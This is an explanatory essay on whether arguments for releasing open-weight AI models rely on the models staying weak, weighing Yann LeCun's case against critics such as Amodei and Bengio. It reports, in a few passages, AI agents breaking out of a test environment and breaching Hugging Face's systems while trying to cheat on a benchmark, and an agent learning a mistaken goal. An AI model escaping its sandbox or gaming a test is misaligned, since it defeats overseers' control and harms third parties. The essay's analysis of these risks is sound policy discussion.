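# Does the case for open AI models depend on the models staying weak?

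## Open weights, rules on use, and the dangers in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have disagreed about whether developers should be free to release powerful models this way. Advocates of openness say they should, and that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. The best known is Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. LeCun also thinks that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are far from human-level intelligence. His critics say the case for openness no longer holds once models become dangerous.

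### What publication allows and what it ends

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and they set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the others. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The glossary published alongside *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, equates the finished weights with the model's "knowledge", so whoever has the file containing them has, for most purposes, the model. The file can be enormous. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model at the centre of the current dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights.

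A hospital that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A researcher can study how the weights produce an answer, which is impossible through a service that returns only text. Anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, mention support for languages that commercial developers neglect as one good use of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on other examples can remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken that habit by accident.

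A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. The weights of Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and 问舟 (2026), of the Chinese technology site IT之家, judged that a single home computer has practically no chance of running them. Many users therefore rent the largest open models from hosting companies. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, counted seven providers offering K3 through one marketplace on the day its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier-sized open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because an amateur can download such a model but will struggle to do much with it.

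The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the service through which people use it. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, suspend an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control. The published file does not include the filters that a company runs on its own servers. The developer can release a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it, and the old one stays in circulation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button." A company that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

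Licences restore little of this control. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. They also explain why the software term "open source" fits these releases badly. It traditionally means that outsiders can see how a product was made, but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and often part of the code. Moonshot uses the term "open weight", and its licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they sell access.

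### Rules on use and rules on models

Laws can regulate how AI is used or the models themselves. A use-level rule binds the person or firm that applies AI to some purpose. For example, regulators require a company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whether a chemist or an AI model came up with the molecule. A model-level rule binds the developer because of what the model can do or how it was trained, regardless of how it is used. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", a category that includes loss of control, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes.

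The choice between regulating developers and regulating use matters more for open models. A company can police the customers of its closed model, and a legislature can reasonably ask it to, but it has no such control over people who use weights it has published. The Stanford HAI brief warned that laws making developers liable for whatever their models generate would burden open developers most, because strangers can modify an open model to produce illegal material. For some harms, it favoured acting at "choke points" downstream of the model. The European Union has put more of the burden on developers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code's drafters emphasised work before release because they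 recognised that monitoring an open model afterwards is difficult.

### Misuse, loss of control and marginal risk

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, as when a fraudster gets a model to write convincing letters or a hacker gets one to search for flaws in a company's software. Loss of control is harm that can happen without anyone wanting it, when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it.

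Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, place misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a slightly different goal from the one its trainers intended. Such an error matters little in a simple game, but loss of control becomes a worry with systems able to pursue a mistaken goal over long periods, conceal what they are doing and resist correction.

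Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe it must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which the systems are outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The lower bar includes incidents that people manage to contain, which are the only kind anyone can study so far. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported one from July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

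Loss of human control can overlap with misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it. Still, the two dangers call for different remedies. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster, and may make the people who run an AI program more careful, but it would not obviously deter the program itself.

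Specialists do not agree that openness makes loss of control more likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts loss of control under a separate heading from open models, and its stated concern about open models is misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release amplifies because they see no substantial evidence that it amplifies this one, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has a stake in the answer.

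The seriousness of either danger depends largely on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, tools and information. If an open model repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the instructions are. The marginal risk may be large if the model corrects a beginner's mistakes at a step where beginners used to fail. The Stanford HAI brief made this the central test for open models and found, in December 2023, that evidence of marginal risk was "quite limited" for many kinds of harm. Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults were an exception, since open image generators had already contributed to documented harm.

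Bengio and colleagues identify a weakness in the test, which is that small increases in risk compound. If each new open model raises the chance of some disaster by 5 per cent of its previous level, ten releases raise it by 63 per cent. Yet each release looks tolerable on its own, and its developer can correctly point out that something almost as capable is already on the internet.

### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

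In 2023 the most prominent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were closed, but Meta had begun to publish the weights of its Llama models. That autumn, as governments gathered for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The signatories acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models but said the same is true of closed ones. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and said that, in their experience, public access and scrutiny made technology safer.

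The dispute reached California's legislature in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including keeping the ability to shut a model down while they still controlled it. LeCun and many open-source developers opposed the bill, arguing that it regulated models themselves and would deter companies from publishing weights. Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A narrower successor, Senate Bill 53, followed a year later.

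Chinese companies then changed the debate. DeepSeek's open R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and on 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight language model available, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot said that it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American maker of the closed Claude models. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that investors were alarmed and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

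The American industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to support open models and avoid premature restrictions on them. Nvidia and Meta signed at the start, Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, it said it sought no ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

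Commercial interest explains some of this line-up, as Axios observed. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them, while Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models that nobody else has. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI also makes most of its money from closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of test scores and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot still had the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Its weights had been public since 4 November. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures exclude unreleased closed models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators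 found Chinese open models in wide use across the American economy, with much of that use hard to track.

In LeCun's view of language models, present and near-term models cannot contribute much to a catastrophe. Some arguments for openness plainly depend on this claim, which can be called the weak-model premise. Others, such as the argument that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, might hold however strong the models become. An argument that doesn't need the premise can still address only misuse. For example, the claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is about people attacking other people, and it is not obvious what it implies about a system that acts against its own operators. The question is therefore both which arguments for openness need the weak-model premise and which address loss of control.

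## LeCun's case: language models are too limited to be dangerous

LeCun makes his case for open release mostly in interviews, talks and posts, and he tends to give the arguments that need the weak-model premise together with those that do not. Both kinds appear in an interview he gave TIME in January 2024 and in a podcast from March of that year, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. As a list of premises, his case runs as follows:

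1. Language models learn from text, which contains only a small part of what people know about the world. They therefore do not understand the physical world, and they cannot really reason or plan.
2. Current models repeat roughly what their public training text contained. Someone looking for a weapon recipe gets nothing from them that a search engine would not supply.
3. Carrying out an attack takes practical skill and resources that a model does not provide.
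4. Much more capable systems will come gradually. If the technology spreads widely, well-meaning people will have better systems than malicious ones.
5. People will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and no assistant can be free of bias. A democracy therefore needs many different assistants, just as it needs many newspapers.
6. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. Everyone else can build their own assistants only if some of the best models are open.

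LeCun concludes that developers should publish their models and that governments should not stop them. His claims about text, public information and practical skill describe weak models, but his claims about bias and cost would be just as true of strong ones.

### Why LeCun thinks language models are limited

In the podcast, LeCun said four abilities are essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, remembering things for a long time, reasoning and planning. He said language models have none of them or only very primitive versions. His explanation starts with how a model writes. It reads the text so far and calculates a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It then adds one of these tokens, usually a likely one, to the text and repeats the process. LeCun compared this to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking.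 In his account, someone explaining a mathematical idea works out the idea before putting it into French or English, whereas a language model produces the words without working out the idea first.

LeCun believes a system needs a world model to plan. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, describes a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. A robot with a good world model could start from a goal, such as a full glass of water, and try out actions in its model until it found a sequence that worked, even in a kitchen it had never seen. According to LeCun, a pure language model does no such search.

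LeCun concedes that some newer systems do a kind of search, in which a language model writes many possible answers and a second network chooses the best. He calls this very primitive, partly because the system searches through strings of words, while people search through abstract ideas of a situation. He also criticizes how companies improve their models by paying experts to write good answers for the models to learn from, because nobody can write answers to every possible question. When a user asks something unusual, he says, a system that had seemed "amazingly smart" suddenly looks stupid.

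An obvious remedy would be to train a similar model on video, and LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't show the texture of the carpet that is about to appear.

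LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns a video into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable detail. Another part receives an incomplete version of the video and is trained to predict the description of the whole, rather than every pixel. LeCun compares this to the physical law that relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature while ignoring the position of each molecule. The main difficulty is that the system can learn to give every video the same description, which is easy to predict but useless.

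LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company raised €1 billion in one day. LeCun believed language models were limited long before he founded the company, but he now has a commercial interest in being right.

Even if LeCun is right about these limits, language models could still be dangerous. His favourite examples of what they cannot do are physical tasks, such as learning to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or loading a dishwasher at the first attempt, as a ten-year-old can. A model that can do neither might still be very good at finding flaws in software. To conclude that limited models are not dangerous, LeCun also has to show that attackers don't need the things these models do well.

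### The comparison with a four-year-old

LeCun supports his claim about text with a calculation. He told TIME that a large language model learns from about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes, and that a person would need 170,000 years to read it all. That is correct if a token averages three quarters of a word and the person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) lists the same reading speed and hours.

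He then compared this with what a child has seen. Here TIME printed two different numbers. LeCun first said that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, but in the multiplication the figure is 60,000. Four years contain only about 35,000 hours, so 60,000 must be a slip. The other figure means 11 waking hours a day, and LeCun used it in the podcast too. It also gives the answer he was after:

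20 million bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

This is about 58 times as much data as the text contains. LeCun rounded the child's total down to 1,000 trillion bytes and said 50 times. Using 60,000 hours would have made it more than 200 times.

The figure of 20 million bytes per second is much less certain than the rest. Le's notes show that LeCun started from the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain, and assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, an online commentary on the podcast, quotes an estimate about ten times lower. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience paper, puts the flow out of the retina at only about a million bits (125,000 bytes) per second, of which only 10,000 bits reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Estimates for the eye's light-sensitive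 cells are far higher. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports one by Zheng and Meister that the cones of one eye produce 1.6 billion bits per second.

The table applies each of these rates to 16,000 waking hours and compares the total with LeCun's 20 trillion bytes of text.

| Point of measurement | Bytes per second | Total by age four (trillion bytes) | Compared with the text |
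|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 11,500 | about 580 times as much |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun) | 20 million | 1,150 | about 58 times as much |
| Both optic nerves (lower estimate) | 2 million | 115 | about 6 times as much |
| Output of the retina | 125,000 | 7.2 | about a third as much |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 1,250 | 0.07 | about 1/280 as much |

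LeCun told TIME he was counting the information reaching the child's visual cortex. By the neuroscience paper's figures, that is far less than the information in the text a language model learns from. This comparison is not quite fair to him, because the eye has already compressed its signal by that point and the text could be compressed too. But the ratio of 50 depends on where the information is counted, and other reasonable choices reverse the result.

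LeCun has since changed the numbers. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet and everything a four-year-old has seen each come to about 100 trillion bytes. His argument now depends on the kind of data. Video is repetitive, and he thinks a learner needs this repetition to discover how things move and fall.

TIME's interviewer objected that text records the whole history of human knowledge, while a small child learns only basic facts about space and objects by looking. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is common sense that nobody writes down, because people learn it before they can speak. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, suggested that language might already contain enough wisdom, in compressed form, for a model to work out how the world behaves. LeCun disagreed, but he acknowledged that philosophers and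 cognitive scientists are divided on the question. Comparing the amount of data that children and models take in will not settle it.

### The arguments that need weak models

When TIME asked about people misusing open models, LeCun called much of what critics say "complete fantasy". He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks, and said the answer was no. He said this was because "current systems are really not that smart". He argued that they cannot invent new things, so they reproduce roughly what is in public data, and "you can get it from Google".

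In the podcast, he added that instructions are only a small part of building a weapon. He said 50 experienced engineers with a precise description of a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. Chemical and biological weapons, he said, demand the same kind of practical expertise, and a language model would not help with that. In a 2023 interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, LeCun also argued that bad actors would lack the chips they need.

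All these arguments depend on models being weak. The comparison with Google fails once a model can work out something that is not in its training data. The argument about practical expertise is stronger, because an attacker needs a laboratory and materials however good the advice is, but it would be much less convincing if a model could correct a beginner's mistakes.

The argument about chips applies best to someone who wants to train a rival model from scratch. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the result of its training, and running or fine-tuning a finished model takes far less computing power than making it. Attackers can rent the largest open models, and smaller ones run on ordinary machines. A shortage of chips therefore protects the public only as long as the models attackers can afford to run are too weak to help them much.

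LeCun limited his claim to current models. Immediately after telling TIME that language models were not dangerous enough to need regulation, he said, "Now, future systems are a different story." He said society could either keep the technology "under wraps" and hope that malicious people never get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that "the bad guys always trail behind". LeCun preferred to open it up, and summed up the idea as "my good AI against your bad AI". This separate argument for openness allows for the possibility that models become dangerous.

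### The argument from diversity of information

TIME also asked whether releasing models openly would still be right as they became more powerful, "even approaching human-level intelligence". LeCun said, "The first-order answer is yes," and gave reasons other than the weakness of language models. He said that AI assistants would replace search engines and come to supply people's "entire information diet", and that the world could not depend on a few companies' closed systems for that. He argued that no company on the American west coast could have produced Wikipedia, because it needed contributions from people everywhere. He said those people would help improve an open AI system, but not one that a company keeps to itself.

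LeCun thinks better engineering cannot produce an unbiased model, because people disagree about what counts as bias. A company that changes its model's answers to please its critics will offend somebody else. In the podcast, he said that the French government would never accept three American companies controlling what its citizens read. He gave examples of what open models already make possible, including a project to adapt Meta's Llama 2 to all 22 of India's official languages and a start-up that wants to offer medical information in the local languages of Senegal, where doctors are scarce.

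This argument does not depend on models staying weak. If anything, it becomes stronger as models improve, because people will rely more on a better assistant, and whoever controls it will have more influence over them.

The diversity argument does not show how much danger is worth accepting in return. In the podcast, LeCun called the concentration of power in closed systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". That is easy to believe if models can do little harm, but much harder if one of them could help somebody start an epidemic. The diversity argument gives a reason for openness at any level of capability, but LeCun's confidence that this reason outweighs all others depends partly on his low opinion of language models. The term "first-order" leaves room for exceptions, but he did not go on to name any.

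Diversity also may not require the most capable models to be open. A model can answer medical questions in a Senegalese language without being able to hack into a bank. LeCun offered a reply in his keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week in June 2026. "In the end, people will just use the best system that's around," he said (transcript in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). If that is true, open models that lag far behind will lose their users to closed ones and add little diversity in practice.

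His proposed solution is Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train one large open model together. Each would use its own data and computers and share only the resulting weights, so no country would have to hand over its archives. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to their own language and values. LeCun told the UN that he had tried and failed to persuade Meta's leadership to play a major part in such a scheme. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from countries including India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and several in Europe. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported his general case for open-source AI.

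### The printing press and LeCun's views in 2026

A few days before the UN speech, LeCun spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The American government had just blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and Kitson reported that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted printing, but that it led to mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He called anyone who blocks AI because it seems dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". He repeated the comparison at the UN.

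Part of the comparison with the printing press depends on models being weak. A printing press copies what somebody has already written, and LeCun said at VivaTech that language models likewise spread knowledge but do not generate it. A model that writes a working program to attack a new target has done more than copy. The political part of the comparison does not depend on models being weak, because a government or company that decides who may use the main source of information has power over everyone else, however capable that source is.

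At the UN, LeCun also made an exception to his view that language models only repeat what they have read. He said that they are smart in coding and mathematics, where they "can invent new things a little bit". He explained that reasoning in these areas takes place largely in symbols, and that a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. A system can therefore practise without people grading its answers. At VivaTech he went further and called language models superhuman at translation and some coding.

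His concession about coding is the biggest change in his position since January 2024, when he told TIME that models could not invent new things and made no exception for any subject. It bears on how dangerous models are because finding and exploiting flaws in software is largely a coding task. In the UN speech he listed cyberattacks among the dangers he considers "very widely overstated", but he did not explain how that fits with his concession.

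LeCun also seems to have changed his view on whether people can control language models. In the 2024 podcast, he agreed with critics that these models are not controllable and proposed a different design with safety rules built into its objectives. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This offers little reassurance about open models, because their users can undo such training.

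Most of his other views have stayed the same. In April 2026 he told an audience that "AI sucks" and that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He still expects other kinds of AI to match human intelligence eventually. In 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would surpass people in most areas, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, and he used the same words to Manyika about machines becoming as intelligent as humans in every domain. In March 2024 he thought this would take at least a decade. In June 2026 he said only that it would not happen in the next two or three years and would take "much longer". LeCun has therefore always held the weak-model premise only for a limited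 period.

LeCun has not become more worried since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He blamed the companies for building "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said that the agents had done what people asked of them. His explanation, careless engineering, could apply to very capable agents too.

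### The attack on Amodei

On 22 November 2026, LeCun attacked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a post on X. He was responding to a July 2023 video in which Amodei told a US Senate committee that a developer who releases a model openly can no longer monitor it or withdraw access. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes LeCun's accusation that, since GPT-2, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" to stay in control. LeCun compared him to the Ottoman rulers who, he said, banned printing in Arabic.

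OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, when Amodei was one of the company's research leaders. It at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce false news. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) describes a later test in which Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the models' output on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 of a version half its size that was already public. The episode supports LeCun's complaint that AI companies have raised the alarm too early before, but it is poor evidence about the models of 2026, which can do far more.

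The charge that Amodei wants to outlaw open models goes beyond Anthropic's stated position, which is mandatory testing without a ban. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs. LeCun could fairly answer that mandatory testing may amount to a ban for any model that fails, and that Anthropic would gain from having fewer open competitors. But in the passages of his post that Faisal quotes, LeCun discusses Amodei's motives and does not dispute what Amodei told the Senate.

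## Arguments for openness that allow for strong models

Microsoft and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter accept Amodei's point that developers cannot withdraw a model they have published. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a prohibition, and none of their reasons was that models are weak.

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that startups and universities can build on an open model without paying to train their own, and that customers can keep their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They asked policymakers to widen startups' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defended distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as a normal technique, but accepted that unlawful copying of closed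 models needs a targeted legal remedy.

Amodei agreed with much of this in the reply Anthropic published. He rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's main security argument depends on the second claim.

### Defenders and attackers with equal models

The signatories expect attackers to use advanced AI whatever happens to open models. An attacker can rent a closed model under a false name or download an open model published by a foreign company. Closed models can also leak. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, points out that even the most powerful closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with access and bad intentions could release it. He believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but he fears leaks more than open releases, because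 developers test a model before they publish it.

If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. Many defenders cannot use closed models freely, so they need open ones. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas open models running locally could affordably check messages for fraud and search logs for intruders. A closed model may also refuse to analyse an attack in case the user is planning one. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model for this reason after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. antirez adds that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss flaws if they are excluded from AI companies' restricted security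 programmes, while attackers can retrain an open model to look for those flaws.

The argument that defenders need the same access to models as attackers does not depend on the models being weak, and it becomes more pressing as attackers' models improve. But it holds only if equal access helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which is harder to show.

LeCun's version, "my good AI against your bad AI", is a stronger claim than the letter's, because he expects the good side to stay ahead. He told TIME that smarter, good systems would take down bad ones, "the same way we have police or armies". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy a gun anywhere, and then agreed that guns are a much bigger danger to them than AI. The example weakens his argument, because by his own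 account the wide availability of guns has not made Americans safe.

An open release also gives attackers and defenders the same model, so defenders can stay ahead only through other advantages, such as greater numbers, more computing power or better knowledge of the systems they protect.

In computer security, defenders do have advantages of this kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, discuss them in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). One of their examples is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unexpected inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no person can match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. A software maker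 can also run a fuzzer before releasing a product and repair the flaws it finds.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the change to be painless this time. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

In biology, the attacker may have the advantage. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed Covid-19 vaccines into use. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* raised the same problem in 2024, in response to the claim that good AIs would defeat bad ones because there are more good people. He argued that attackers can choose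 the weapon that is hardest to defend against and prepare it in secret. By the time defenders start looking for a cure, the infection is already growing exponentially, so outnumbering the attackers is little help.

Even if AI sped up the design of vaccines as much as the design of viruses, people would still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, while a virus would spread by itself. An attacker can therefore have a large advantage over a defender with an equally strong model, and that advantage could grow as models improve.

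Defenders of openness have answered this in two ways. antirez argues that developers could leave some branches of biology out of the training data and still produce a model useful for other things. A user could try to supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Amodei also sees promise in research on training models in separate modules. However, this answer makes a strong model safe to publish by keeping it weak in the field where attackers have the advantage, so the case for openness still depends on weakness in that field.

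Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. LeCun makes a similar point about skill, but Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to raise these barriers, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products more effectively. How much this would help depends on whether Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get. Amodei proposes testing models before release to settle such questions.

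Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models and campaigns for more of them, bases his argument on the lag between closed and open models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), he predicts "far stronger models" with greater risks, and calls the lag a "natural buffer". It gives people time to study what the best closed models can do and prepare for it before anyone can download something similar. He thinks publishing the weights of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, would have done relatively little harm in July 2026. But he sees serious risks in opening a model that is alone at the frontier.

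Such a buffer helps only against threats that defenders can deal with before it runs out. A software company can repair a serious flaw within the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December 2026, but nobody has ever developed, tested and distributed a vaccine against a new virus that quickly.

### Keeping AI out of a few hands

The letter's other security argument is that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because intruders can breach those models and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They wrote that when many applications rely on the same model, one flaw can expose all of them, much as worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows.

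Dependence is also a political problem, because whoever controls a closed model decides who may use it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, discussed this with Lambert in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* in March 2026. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened the company's business with military contractors.

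Ball's argument assumes very strong AI, perhaps even superintelligence. He expects people to depend on it in daily life and in exercising their freedoms. He said the government will have legitimate security reasons to control it, but officials may also want to stop people from using it to challenge those in power. He called open weights "the insurance policy" in this conflict. He said people abroad already feared that an American president angry with a country such as Brazil would switch off the public services there that run on American closed models. The American block on foreign users of Anthropic's models came three months later.

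antirez is more worried about company bosses. He considers it possible that AI will cause human extinction, and he objects that a few chief executives are making the hard choices for everybody, although nobody selected them for the task. His own remedy is a joint safety organisation with experts from all over the world, which governments would recognise. One can therefore share his worry about power without concluding that every model should be open.

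Like LeCun's argument about diversity of information, the argument about power gets stronger as AI improves. But a strong model may give its users the means to do physical damage as well as influence over what others read. Democracies generally want influence over the media spread among many groups, but military force kept under a single authority. Spreading power widely is therefore easy to defend for a model that translates and answers questions, but much harder for one that could shut down a power grid, and a single general-purpose model may be able to do all of these things.

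Bengio doubts that openness does much to spread power. Training the most advanced models costs so much that he expects very few organisations to do it, and he expects those few to have immense power whether or not they publish the results. He would rather force them to include outside interests in their governance, make them disclose what their models can do, and give trustworthy researchers controlled access to the code.

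The cost of running large models adds to his doubts. Lambert guessed in March that an open model with two trillion weights would need about 80 servers full of Nvidia chips, at $100,000 a day.

Still, hosting companies can compete to run an open model, so a user who has a dispute with one can switch to another. Published weights also stay public if the developer changes its mind, whereas a promise of good governance may not last. But publishing weights guarantees access only to the models already published. Meta, for years the best-known publisher of open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

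### Who would pay for open models?

Ball raised a different objection on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He argued that a market dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). If he is right, opening models to free people from a few companies would leave them dependent on the government.

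Ball's reasoning is economic. A company spends a great deal on training a model and has to earn the money back while the model is still among the best. Willison quotes Ball's estimate from June that this period lasts only a few months before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A free model of similar quality reduces profits further, because customers can pay a hosting company little more than the cost of running it. Closed developers then have less profit to spend on the next model, and investors have less reason to make up the difference. Ball thinks that eventually only the state will pay for training. He said that when he was in government, supporters of rapid AI progress lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models cheaply and give them away.

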